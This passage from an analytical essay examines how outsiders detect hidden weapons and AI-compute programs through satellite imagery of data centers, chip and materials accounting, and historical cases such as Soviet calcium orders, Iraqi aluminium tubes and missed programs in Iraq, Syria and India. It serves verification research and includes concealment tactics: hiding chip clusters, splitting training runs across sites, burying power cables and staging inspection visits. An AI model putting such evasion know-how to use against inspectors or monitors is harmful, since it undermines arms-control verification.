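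The estimates also differ for the first phase, which already exists. SemiAnalysis put it at 120 megawatts, while Lebanon24 gives nearly 200. One figure may refer to IT power and the other to the whole site, but neither report explains the difference. The campus has no conventional central chiller plant, because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. An analyst who looks for large chillers might underestimate the site's power.

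SemiAnalysis learned on its visit that Envision is building the campus for two internet companies, which it did not name. The wind farms that should supply over 60 percent of the electricity for the first two phases stand about 80 kilometres apart. Someone with only satellite images could track construction month by month but could not identify the customers or be sure where the electricity came from.

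### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

When Epoch AI launched its database of AI data centers in November 2025, it listed 13 large sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, a share that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) rounds to 15 percent. Some reports, including Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, mistakenly gave 15 percent as the share of compute at hidden sites.

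Epoch AI has since added many more sites, including some in China. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

Compute missing from Epoch AI's database isn't necessarily secret. The database prioritizes the largest sites and omits most that opened before 2024, and the many data centers smaller than 100 megawatts may add up to a substantial amount. Still, the unmapped compute leaves a lot of room for a hidden program. In late 2025 it came to about 12.5 million H100-equivalents, around 125 times what xAI used to train Grok 4.

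The coverage figure also can't reveal a hidden stock of chips. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the compute at known sites by the total it infers from chip sales. If a government made or bought chips that the sales estimates missed, both numbers would omit them, and the 46 percent would stay the same or slightly overstate coverage.

### What goes on inside the building

Outsiders may not know who is using a data center, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms. A rival who saw a new Amazon building in a satellite image could not tell whether Anthropic was renting all of it, part of it or none.

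Images of the roof don't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, or how hard they are working. Cooling equipment shows the most heat that the owner expects to remove, but a picture can't show how fast the fans are turning. The chips counted at one site can't necessarily all work on one model, because Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

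The quality of the work is even harder to infer. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical top speed. Chips rarely reach it, and they lose different amounts of time to faults, slow connections and poor software. Two companies with identical buildings and the same chips could therefore get very different amounts of useful training, even before accounting for differences in methods and data.

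AI and compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips were all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists survey is more optimistic, though its author had worked on Epoch AI's database and so is not an independent judge of it. Results since then partly support both views. Analysts can now estimate a large site's power capacity fairly well, but they still infer the chips mainly from what the owner was buying at the time.

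### Small and scattered sites

These methods work best on very large sites with ordinary designs. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. For now, some large amounts of compute have almost no cooling signature, even though nobody is trying to disguise them.

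Scher and Thiergart, who studied how countries could check compliance with an AI treaty, think a state could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 AI chips. The cluster would need about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centers worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a determined state could hide the extra cooling easily enough. Chips do more work per watt every year, so a site with a given computing capacity can be smaller and harder to notice each year.

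Developers can also split a training run across data centers, as Google did with its early Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one site with 100,000. They suggest that a government might accept an extra cost of 30 percent, though the figure is illustrative and nobody has measured it for such a run.

In their example, twenty sites would have been enough to match the compute xAI used for Grok 4. Matching Colossus 2 as it stood in November 2026 would take about 220 sites of that size, each with its own staff and power supply, and each would give rivals another chance to notice. Scattering chips can hide a modest program much more easily than one meant to outbuild the largest American companies.

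Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors watch for new data centers but rely mainly on tracking the chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 factories worldwide make these advanced chips, and an inspector who has followed a chip from one of them still has a record of it even if its owner installs it in a building that looks like a warehouse.

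## Purchases of calcium, aluminium tubes and AI chips

An inspector who follows chips from the factory is keeping accounts. In the simplest version, an observer adds up everything the makers have produced, subtracts what known owners hold, and treats the rest as missing:

missing = produced − accounted for

This works best for an input that a program needs, few suppliers make and few other customers want. Adding up the world's concrete, for example, would not reveal a hidden reactor. As with krypton-85, the remainder includes the errors in both figures, and it omits the output of any supplier the observer doesn't know about.

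Often an observer sees only one buyer's orders. The observer must work out what the goods are for and, if that is clear, how much the buyer could make with them. American and British analysts did both fairly well with a Soviet order for calcium in 1947. In 2002 the CIA misjudged the purpose of Iraqi orders for aluminium tubes. The purpose of AI chips is rarely in doubt, but nobody has a reliable count of how many have been diverted.

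### Thirty tons of calcium a month

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin and reported that his plant had just started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. He believed it had something to do with atomic explosives, but wrongly thought the calcium was for slowing something down. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his office recognised the real use at once. During the war Nikolaus Riehl's team in Berlin had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal, and Riehl was now working for the Soviets. By mid-January 1947 the Americans had confirmed the report and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, purified by distillation.

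The purity mattered because natural uranium can only just sustain a chain reaction in a reactor. Boron absorbs neutrons, and boron in the calcium would end up in the uranium metal. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron.

The analysts then checked whether ordinary uses could explain the order. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium metal a month for removing gas from radio tubes, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. Neither use needed distilled metal. In the United States only two companies made calcium metal, and they sold three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. The Soviet order came to 360 tons a year, at least 70 times as much. The British also surveyed ordinary uses in their own country and on the continent. An order for so much calcium of such high purity was very unlikely without a uranium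 program, so its likelihood ratio was high despite calcium's ordinary uses.

### From calcium to plutonium

Chemists can make uranium metal by heating uranium fluoride with calcium, which pulls the fluorine away. Each uranium atom in the fluoride comes with four fluorine atoms, and it takes two calcium atoms to remove them. A uranium atom weighs about 238 units and two calcium atoms weigh about 80, so a perfect process would make three tons of uranium for every ton of calcium. Real plants do worse. Union Carbide, one of the two American makers, helped the analysts to judge how much worse, and they calculated that a plant distilling 25 tons of calcium a month could support 50 to 60 tons of uranium. In round numbers:

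uranium metal ≈ 2.2 × distilled calcium

That much calcium would make 600 to 720 tons of uranium a year. The analysts assumed that the Soviets would copy the American reactors at Hanford, which ran at about 250 megawatts each. Two such reactors would need 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year after that, so the calcium plant was about the right size to supply both. The analysts expected each ton of uranium to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, or 100 to 200 kilograms a year. The usual rule of one gram a day per megawatt gives a consistent figure of about 180 kilograms for two reactors running all year. At the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb, 100 to 200 kilograms would be enough for 12 to 25 bombs a year.

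By mid-1949 the Soviets had 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make about 1,500 tons of uranium metal. Analysts studying uranium ore thought the Soviet Union probably had 850 tons of uranium and could not have more than 1,320. The agencies relied on the ore figure, as they did in forecasting the first Soviet test, and based their 1949 estimate on one large reactor, though the calcium suggested two.

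The CIA learned in 1956 that the first Soviet production reactor had run at 100 megawatts, and that later reactors had raised the total to perhaps 700 or 800 by the mid-1950s. The calcium estimate of 500 megawatts was therefore too high for 1949 and too low for 1955. Lowenhaupt thinks the numbers "weren't too bad", which seems fair for a calculation based on one ingredient, although he is judging his own office's work.

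Lowenhaupt is more critical of what the analysts overlooked. The Soviets had asked Bitterfeld to design a similar plant in the Soviet Union, and the plans for its first stage left room to double the output. He thinks this was the clue to the program's long-term size, but nobody followed it up. The specifications contained another clue. In November 1946 the Soviets asked for a purity they had evidently calculated from theory, and in February 1947 they switched to a more realistic figure, which they could do because their first reactor had started on Christmas Day. Lowenhaupt's office noticed the change but attributed it to experiments on a small mock-up.

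The orders also did not track the program's progress consistently. Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium in July 1948 and did not resume until August 1949. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had started their own distillation plant, and Lowenhaupt still believed this when he wrote his article. Someone who had only the orders could have concluded that the program was stalling in the year before its first bomb. As a program matures, the buyer tends to learn to make inputs domestically and stops leaving purchase records for them.

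### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. Iraq had worked on centrifuges before the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. The Americans got some of the tubes to examine after a seizure overseas. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has most of the US government's nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket 81 millimetres across.

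The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential commission's 2005 review of American intelligence, sets out the technical dispute in detail.

| Feature | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | The CIA thought it pointed to a nuclear use | Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in the Nasser 81, and 14 other countries used it in rockets |
| Size | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Exactly the size of the tubes in the Nasser 81 |
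| Precision | Seemed finer than a rocket needs | Coarser than centrifuge builders usually want |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American maker quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Performance | Tests suggested that the tubes could enrich uranium | Iraq's own pre-war prototype had four to five times the capacity |

The CIA's best argument was that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. The better machines of the 1980s had depended on German engineers, and without foreign help Iraq had managed only older designs with aluminium rotors. The Department of Energy replied that one of those designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant. The two sides also disagreed about whether the tubes were strong enough. A contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute without trouble, but they interpreted the results of faster tests in January 2003 differently.

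The quantities were odd too. Because each centrifuge would have been weak, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy noted that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many, and that a centrifuge plant needs many other specialised parts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* explains that Iraq should have been looking for hundreds of thousands of these parts, and there was no sign of this. Iraq did try to buy magnets and balancing machines, which the CIA cited as evidence of a centrifuge program, but these have many other uses.

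### How the CIA came to be sure

The CIA had some reason for confidence, because the US Army's experts on conventional weapons had told it that the tubes would make poor rockets. But the two army analysts responsible did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Department of Energy had circulated those dimensions in an August 2001 report, which the analysts later said they had never received.

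In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency turned the idea down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. In 1947, by contrast, Lowenhaupt's colleagues asked who else bought calcium before they decided what the purchases meant.

The agencies set out their joint position in October 2002 in the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal summary of their views for policymakers. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), about ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority. A majority is weaker evidence than it looks when the voters have relied on each other's work, as the CIA had relied on the army's. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes.

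The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on the other purchases and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. This conclusion was wrong, although the department had been right about the tubes. Only the State Department's bureau dissented on both the tubes and the program.

Everyone agreed that the tubes could be made into centrifuges, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely Iraq was to order these particular tubes for centrifuges and for rockets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both purposes seemed equally likely at first. Suppose also that engineers copying their own rocket would order its exact size with probability 0.9, while centrifuge engineers, who could choose among many sizes, would match it by accident with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio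 is then about 45 to 1 against centrifuges, and the probability that the tubes were for centrifuges falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

The CIA argued that the match was deliberate and the rockets were a cover story. If one centrifuge program in five would disguise its orders this way, the 0.02 becomes about 0.2, and the chance of centrifuges is 18 percent. Rockets are still much more likely, and one in five may be too generous an allowance for deception. The former head of Iraq's enrichment program later said that rockets would have been a poor disguise for a country that had trouble importing anything.

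Some analysts went further and treated Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as a sign of guilt. Iraq would have made this claim whether or not it was true, so it was not evidence either way. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts took evidence both for and against it as support. They had been badly surprised in 1991 by how much Iraq had hidden, and they did not want to be fooled again.

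### What the inquiries found

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, reached the same conclusion and found that Iraq's centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991.

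Its interviews also turned up explanations for the tubes' precision and careful packaging. In 2000 an Iraqi committee tried to make the rockets more accurate by making them more alike. The 1997 drawings let the weight of a tube vary by 150 grams either way, and the committee cut this to 30. An engineer then demanded walls twice as even as the rockets needed, to be sure the finished tubes would pass military inspection. The tubes were packaged carefully because older ones had corroded in outdoor storage, which had angered the head of the military industries.

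The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that the rocket explanation left some questions unanswered. Shortly before the war, Iraq began using rougher, domestically made tubes, so the rockets may never have needed such precise ones. The group attributed much of this to inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors. Outsiders could hardly have guessed this from the tubes alone, because unusual precision can result from an engineer's fear as well as from a demanding purpose.

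### The Megaspeed gap

The purpose of an Nvidia data-center chip is clear. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but how many have reached China anyway is disputed. That number also affects estimates made from satellite images, which depend partly on records of chip sales.

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Subtracting these from the imports leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the total.

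These chips allegedly went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but the US government put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diverting chips. Equipment can also be missing from a count because it is still in boxes, in transit, or at a site that nobody visited. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

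### The estimate from diverted chips

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of restricted chips had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It calculated this in two ways, one starting from chips that left the legal trade and the other from chips on sale inside China. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

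For the first method, Epoch AI collected a dozen cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and without it the total would drop to 171,000. Another 141,000 come from a case against people tied to the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion in equipment. The indictment states that $510 million of it reached China and implies that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. No court has ruled on most of the allegations.

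Epoch AI then discounts the cases for mistakes in the allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scales the result up for cases that nobody has discovered. In outline:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that is real and reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that journalists or investigators have discovered. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note in the same report gives 60 percent as the upper end.

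The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. If three-quarters of the Supermicro equipment, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's usual 20 percent discount for inaccurate reports reduces this to about 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the estimate.

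| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full model, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone therefore reproduces almost the whole interval. The accuracy of the reports matters much less: Epoch AI thinks between 61 and 94 percent of what the reports allege is right, and moving across that range at a detection rate of 25 percent changes the estimate only from about 470,000 to 720,000.

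Epoch AI estimated the detection rate by analogy, drawing on research into the share of tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent) that is detected. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

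### The estimate from chips on sale

The main advantage of the second method is that it doesn't require a detection rate for diversions. It multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers and spoke to 25 of them, and in August The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips.

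For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which makes 117,000 chips. Some buyers probably get chips without going through a seller. Epoch AI estimates that sellers handle 82 percent of the trade, and dividing by that share gives about 143,000 chips for the year. The volume per seller is the least certain input, since the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. For 2024 and 2025 together, the method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

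The two methods should agree, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade and then find a buyer. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but this is at best mildly reassuring. The top of each interval is nine or ten times the bottom, so the intervals would overlap comfortably even if one method were wrong by a factor of three.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion cases. Occasional very large draws from either estimate pull the average up, so the combined median of 660,000 lies closer to the higher figure. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. They may be related, because both methods rely heavily on what reporters could find out.

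### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, had already published an estimate for 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the estimate through 2025. The table uses the numbers that Epoch AI compiled for comparison, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

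| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The Epoch AI and CNAS estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing capacity, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were recent models. The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting sellers and several of its numbers.

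As another check, CNAS looked at three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 offers of restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers might advertise the same chips, and sellers have reason to exaggerate. Stock on one day is also a different quantity from annual sales, so the figure may be close to the main estimate by coincidence.

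Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia called the trade in smuggled chips "a drop in the bucket". That is defensible on a world scale, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3 percent of all AI compute, but they would be roughly a third of China's. The Chinese share would be about a fifth at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and more than half at the top.

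Even a correct total would not reveal a hidden program, because an observer also needs to know where the chips went and whether anyone has gathered a large share of them in one place. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents are comparable to all the compute xAI had at the end of 2025, but one seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Chips scattered among hundreds of such buyers could not train a leading model.

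### Serial numbers in loan filings

In November 2026 Bloomberg traced some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data center in Shanghai with links to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. The Straits Times carries the story as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Chinese company there had borrowed 96 million yuan and pledged a rack of computers as security. Bloomberg took the rack's serial number from the lender's filing and entered it in a manufacturer's public warranty database, which matched it to a cabinet holding 72 Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell chips to go to China without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive had once said that such cabinets, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

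The New York Times then searched hundreds of pages of similar filings and found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three companies in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026). Most contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained Blackwells. The United States began allowing H200 sales to China in December 2025, but many of the filings were made earlier. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that the company had followed the rules and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China.

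A serial number that matches a manufacturer's records is strong evidence, much stronger than a seller's claim about his stock. A dishonest borrower could pledge a machine he doesn't have, but he would still need a genuine serial number. The filings do not show how the equipment got to China or who sent it, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site.

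The numbers are also small. If each server holds eight chips, as is usual, 400 servers contain about 3,200, or around half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate. The records cover only equipment pledged for loans, so a company with enough cash, or a government laboratory, would not appear in them. Bloomberg also reviewed construction plans for the Shanghai site, which local media describe as designed for up to 800,000 servers. Chinese chips could hardly have provided the planned processing power with the planned electricity supply. The plans are evidence of what the developers hoped to install, and the filings account for only a fraction of it.

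These records might be more useful for testing the detection rate. If investigators checked 400 pledged servers against their existing cases and found that they already knew about 100, for example, that would suggest a detection rate of around 25 percent. Owners who list restricted hardware in a regulatory filing are probably not the most careful ones, so the true rate would be lower. The estimate would still be better than one borrowed from tax evasion, because it would be based on chip smuggling itself.

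On 30 November Nvidia said it would require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. CNAS had recommended something similar in 2025. If the tracking works, future accounts could rely less on visits to data centers and guesses about sellers. It would not help find chips that went missing before the rule took effect, or cover the chips that Huawei makes in China.

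## Programs that were missed for years

Signatures are less reliable than successes such as Reeves's power lines and the debris of 1949 suggest. The Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria and India each hid a weapons program, or an important part of one, from rivals who had already seen some trace of it.

### Germ weapons behind a medicine maker

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and within about two years set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medicines but in fact developed weapons at dozens of institutes and plants. It came to employ some 30,000 people. The armed forces had their own laboratories.

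Biological weapons programs are well suited to civilian cover because they use much of the same equipment as civilian plants. A steel tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and vaccine plants and weapons plants both need sealed rooms and filtered air. The machines that would reveal a weapons plant, such as those that mill dried bacteria into a powder fine enough to inhale, are indoors.

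American officials were suspicious anyway. Their best clue came from Sverdlovsk, the Urals city whose electricity grid Reeves had traced. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people there. The US government thought spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

The Soviet explanation was believable because anthrax occurred in the region's livestock and people can catch it from meat. New cases also appeared for about six weeks, whereas many experts expected anyone who had inhaled spores to fall ill within days. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, found the meat story plausible. To settle the question, outsiders needed to know where the victims had been and whether the disease had started in their lungs or intestines. Soviet officials controlled the evidence on both, and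 the KGB took away the hospital records.

Meselson led a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The researchers found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the military laboratory on 2 April 1979. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Spores can apparently stay in the lungs for weeks before they germinate, which would explain the late cases.

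Even a correct interpretation of the evidence in 1979 would have exposed only one military laboratory. In 1984 the US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but it knew little about Biopreparat's purpose or size. That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He explained what the civilian institutes were for and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991, but Soviet officials still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the program had continued.

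Many Soviet officials made the opposite mistake. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons program in 1969, but they assumed this was a trick. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, believed it until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a program. He defected to the United States the next year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

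### Iraq's obsolete method

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq set out to enrich uranium in secret. It put much of its effort into electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve slightly more sharply and land in a separate collector. The Americans had used this method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, then abandoned it for gaseous diffusion because it needed so much labour and electricity. Western analysts expected a country starting in the 1980s to choose centrifuges, and Iraq's work on centrifuges helped keep their attention there.

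Iraq had picked an enrichment method that uses far more power than centrifuges, but its engineers took care to reduce the visible signs. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, they left the site without a security fence and buried the cables that brought power from a substation several kilometres away, so anyone tracing power lines as Reeves did would have found nothing to follow. An Austrian company machined large iron parts for the magnets, apparently without knowing what they were for.

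IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but they checked the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared and did not enter the buildings where Iraqi scientists were developing the separators. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes this as a general weakness of the agency's inspections, especially before the 1990s. Inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Outsiders discovered the programs at those sites, or the countries running them abandoned them, before any produced a weapon.

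When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than 20. After the war, an Iraqi defector described the separators Iraq was using to enrich uranium. In late June, inspectors reached a military base near Fallujah as trucks were driving out with the equipment, and they photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in early July, about nine years after it had begun.

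Bayes' theorem would not have prevented this mistake, because it compares only the explanations someone has thought of. An analyst who considered electromagnetic separation possible would have seen the iron parts as strong evidence for it, while anyone else would have taken them for heavy machinery. The CIA later misread the aluminium tubes partly in reaction to this failure.

### A building beside the Euphrates

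Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001 with North Korean help. The design closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which runs on natural uranium and makes plutonium suitable for bombs. American intelligence had reports of North Korean nuclear specialists visiting Syria. By 2006 it had found a large building under construction at the site but could not tell what it was.

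The Syrians put plain outer walls and a flat roof around the reactor hall to hide the shape that would have reminded analysts of Yongbyon. Underground pipes were to carry cooling water from the river, so there was no cooling tower. The site also lacked the obvious power lines and air defences that might have marked it as important. The reactor had not started, so it was not yet heating the river or producing spent fuel, whose reprocessing would have released krypton-85.

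In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. They showed the top of a reactor, where the openings for fuel and control rods were arranged much as at Yongbyon. Another photograph showed a manager from Yongbyon's fuel plant beside the Syrian official. Israel destroyed the building that September.

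Even without the photographs, analysts could have inferred more than they did, but probably not enough to be sure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had begun with a 5 percent chance that Syria was building a reactor, and that the North Korean visits were four times as likely if there was a reactor, and an unexplained building in a desert valley three times as likely. The building alone would raise the chance to about 14 percent. The visits and the building together would raise it to about 39 percent, if they were independent, which would justify a much closer look but hardly an air raid.

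In April 2008 American officials said they were highly confident that the Syrian building in the photographs had been a reactor. They had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no reprocessing plant.

### What India learned from 1995

India's 1974 test had shown that it could set off a nuclear explosion, but outsiders missed its decision to test again in 1998. American satellites had detected preparations at the Pokhran test site in late 1995. The American ambassador used the evidence to press India to stop, and the story reached the newspapers.

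David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the 1998 failure at the request of the CIA's director. He said at a press conference (transcript in CIA, 1998) that the American intervention had probably prevented a test in 1995 or 1996. But it had also shown India which preparations analysts were looking for. Before the next attempt, Indian engineers hid those preparations by working largely at night and returning heavy equipment to its usual place by morning.

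India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pike (1998), in *A Major Intelligence Failure*, notes that on the afternoon of the first tests the US president's national security adviser still had no independent confirmation of them. The explosions were underground, so aircraft could not simply collect debris. Seismic stations recorded the first day's tests but apparently not the two much smaller ones that India announced on 13 May.

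Concealment explains only part of the surprise. Jeremiah attributed it about equally to American failure and Indian success. India had developed its program at home, so analysts had fewer foreign purchases to follow, and only a few senior people knew that a test was coming. Other Indian officials gave reassurances that some of them may have believed.

The larger problem was that American officials expected Indian politicians to behave like their own. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power in March 1998 after openly promising to make India a nuclear-armed state. Analysts and policymakers expected the party to drop the promise once it saw the costs, which included economic sanctions. Jeremiah thought the BJP was in a hurry because its previous government had lasted only 13 days. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* reports that many observers,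 and some senior intelligence officials, thought the election should have led to much closer attention to possible test preparations.

Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. Jeremiah's team put ten analysts and three support staff on the old material for about five days, and they found signs that might have suggested a test. But similar activity had been going on at Pokhran since the early 1990s, so an analyst would have had to judge whether the last few days looked unusual. The reviewers also knew which days to examine. Their result shows that more analysts might have given a warning, but we can't tell from it how often the same signs would have led to a false alarm. Jeremiah doubted that any warning could have stopped the tests.

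### Why the traces were not enough

Four causes recur in these cases: equipment with civilian uses, wrong expectations, deliberate concealment, and traces that nobody connected. Programs were hardest to detect when these causes combined. Burying power cables helped Iraq more because nobody was looking for a plant that needed so much power, and India's night work fooled a single analyst whose superiors did not expect a test.

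Wrong expectations were probably the most harmful, because they also determine what evidence agencies collect. An agency that expects centrifuges asks its agents about centrifuges, and an agency that expects no test assigns one person to watch for it. Jeremiah wanted the agencies to bring in outside experts and have some analysts deliberately look for a different conclusion from the same evidence. These remedies require few resources, but they work only if somebody proposes the right alternative. An outsider in 1988 might have proposed a dozen enrichment methods without mentioning one that the United States had abandoned.

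Iran is a larger example than Syria of traces that outsiders failed to connect. In 2018 Israel seized an archive from the Amad Plan, the nuclear weapons program that Iran had halted in 2003. Albright and Burkhard, in *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure*, list 20 main sites from the program. Outsiders had not recognised nine of them as part of it, and knew both the location and some of the activities of only seven. Two of the nine unrecognised sites were tunnel complexes visible on commercial satellite images, so better pictures would not have solved the problem of connecting them to the program.

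Foreign visitors can also miss a hidden program. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes how staff at Israel's Dimona reactor spent weeks preparing for each American visit to hide an underground plant for separating plutonium. Argentina similarly hid an enrichment plant that it began in 1978. Satellite pictures led the American embassy's nuclear attaché to ask for a visit. A former Argentine official, quoted in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, recalled that his side "organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged". A staged tour may leave a visitor more confident in the wrong answer than someone who has seen only the satellite pictures.

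### Too much alarm or too little?

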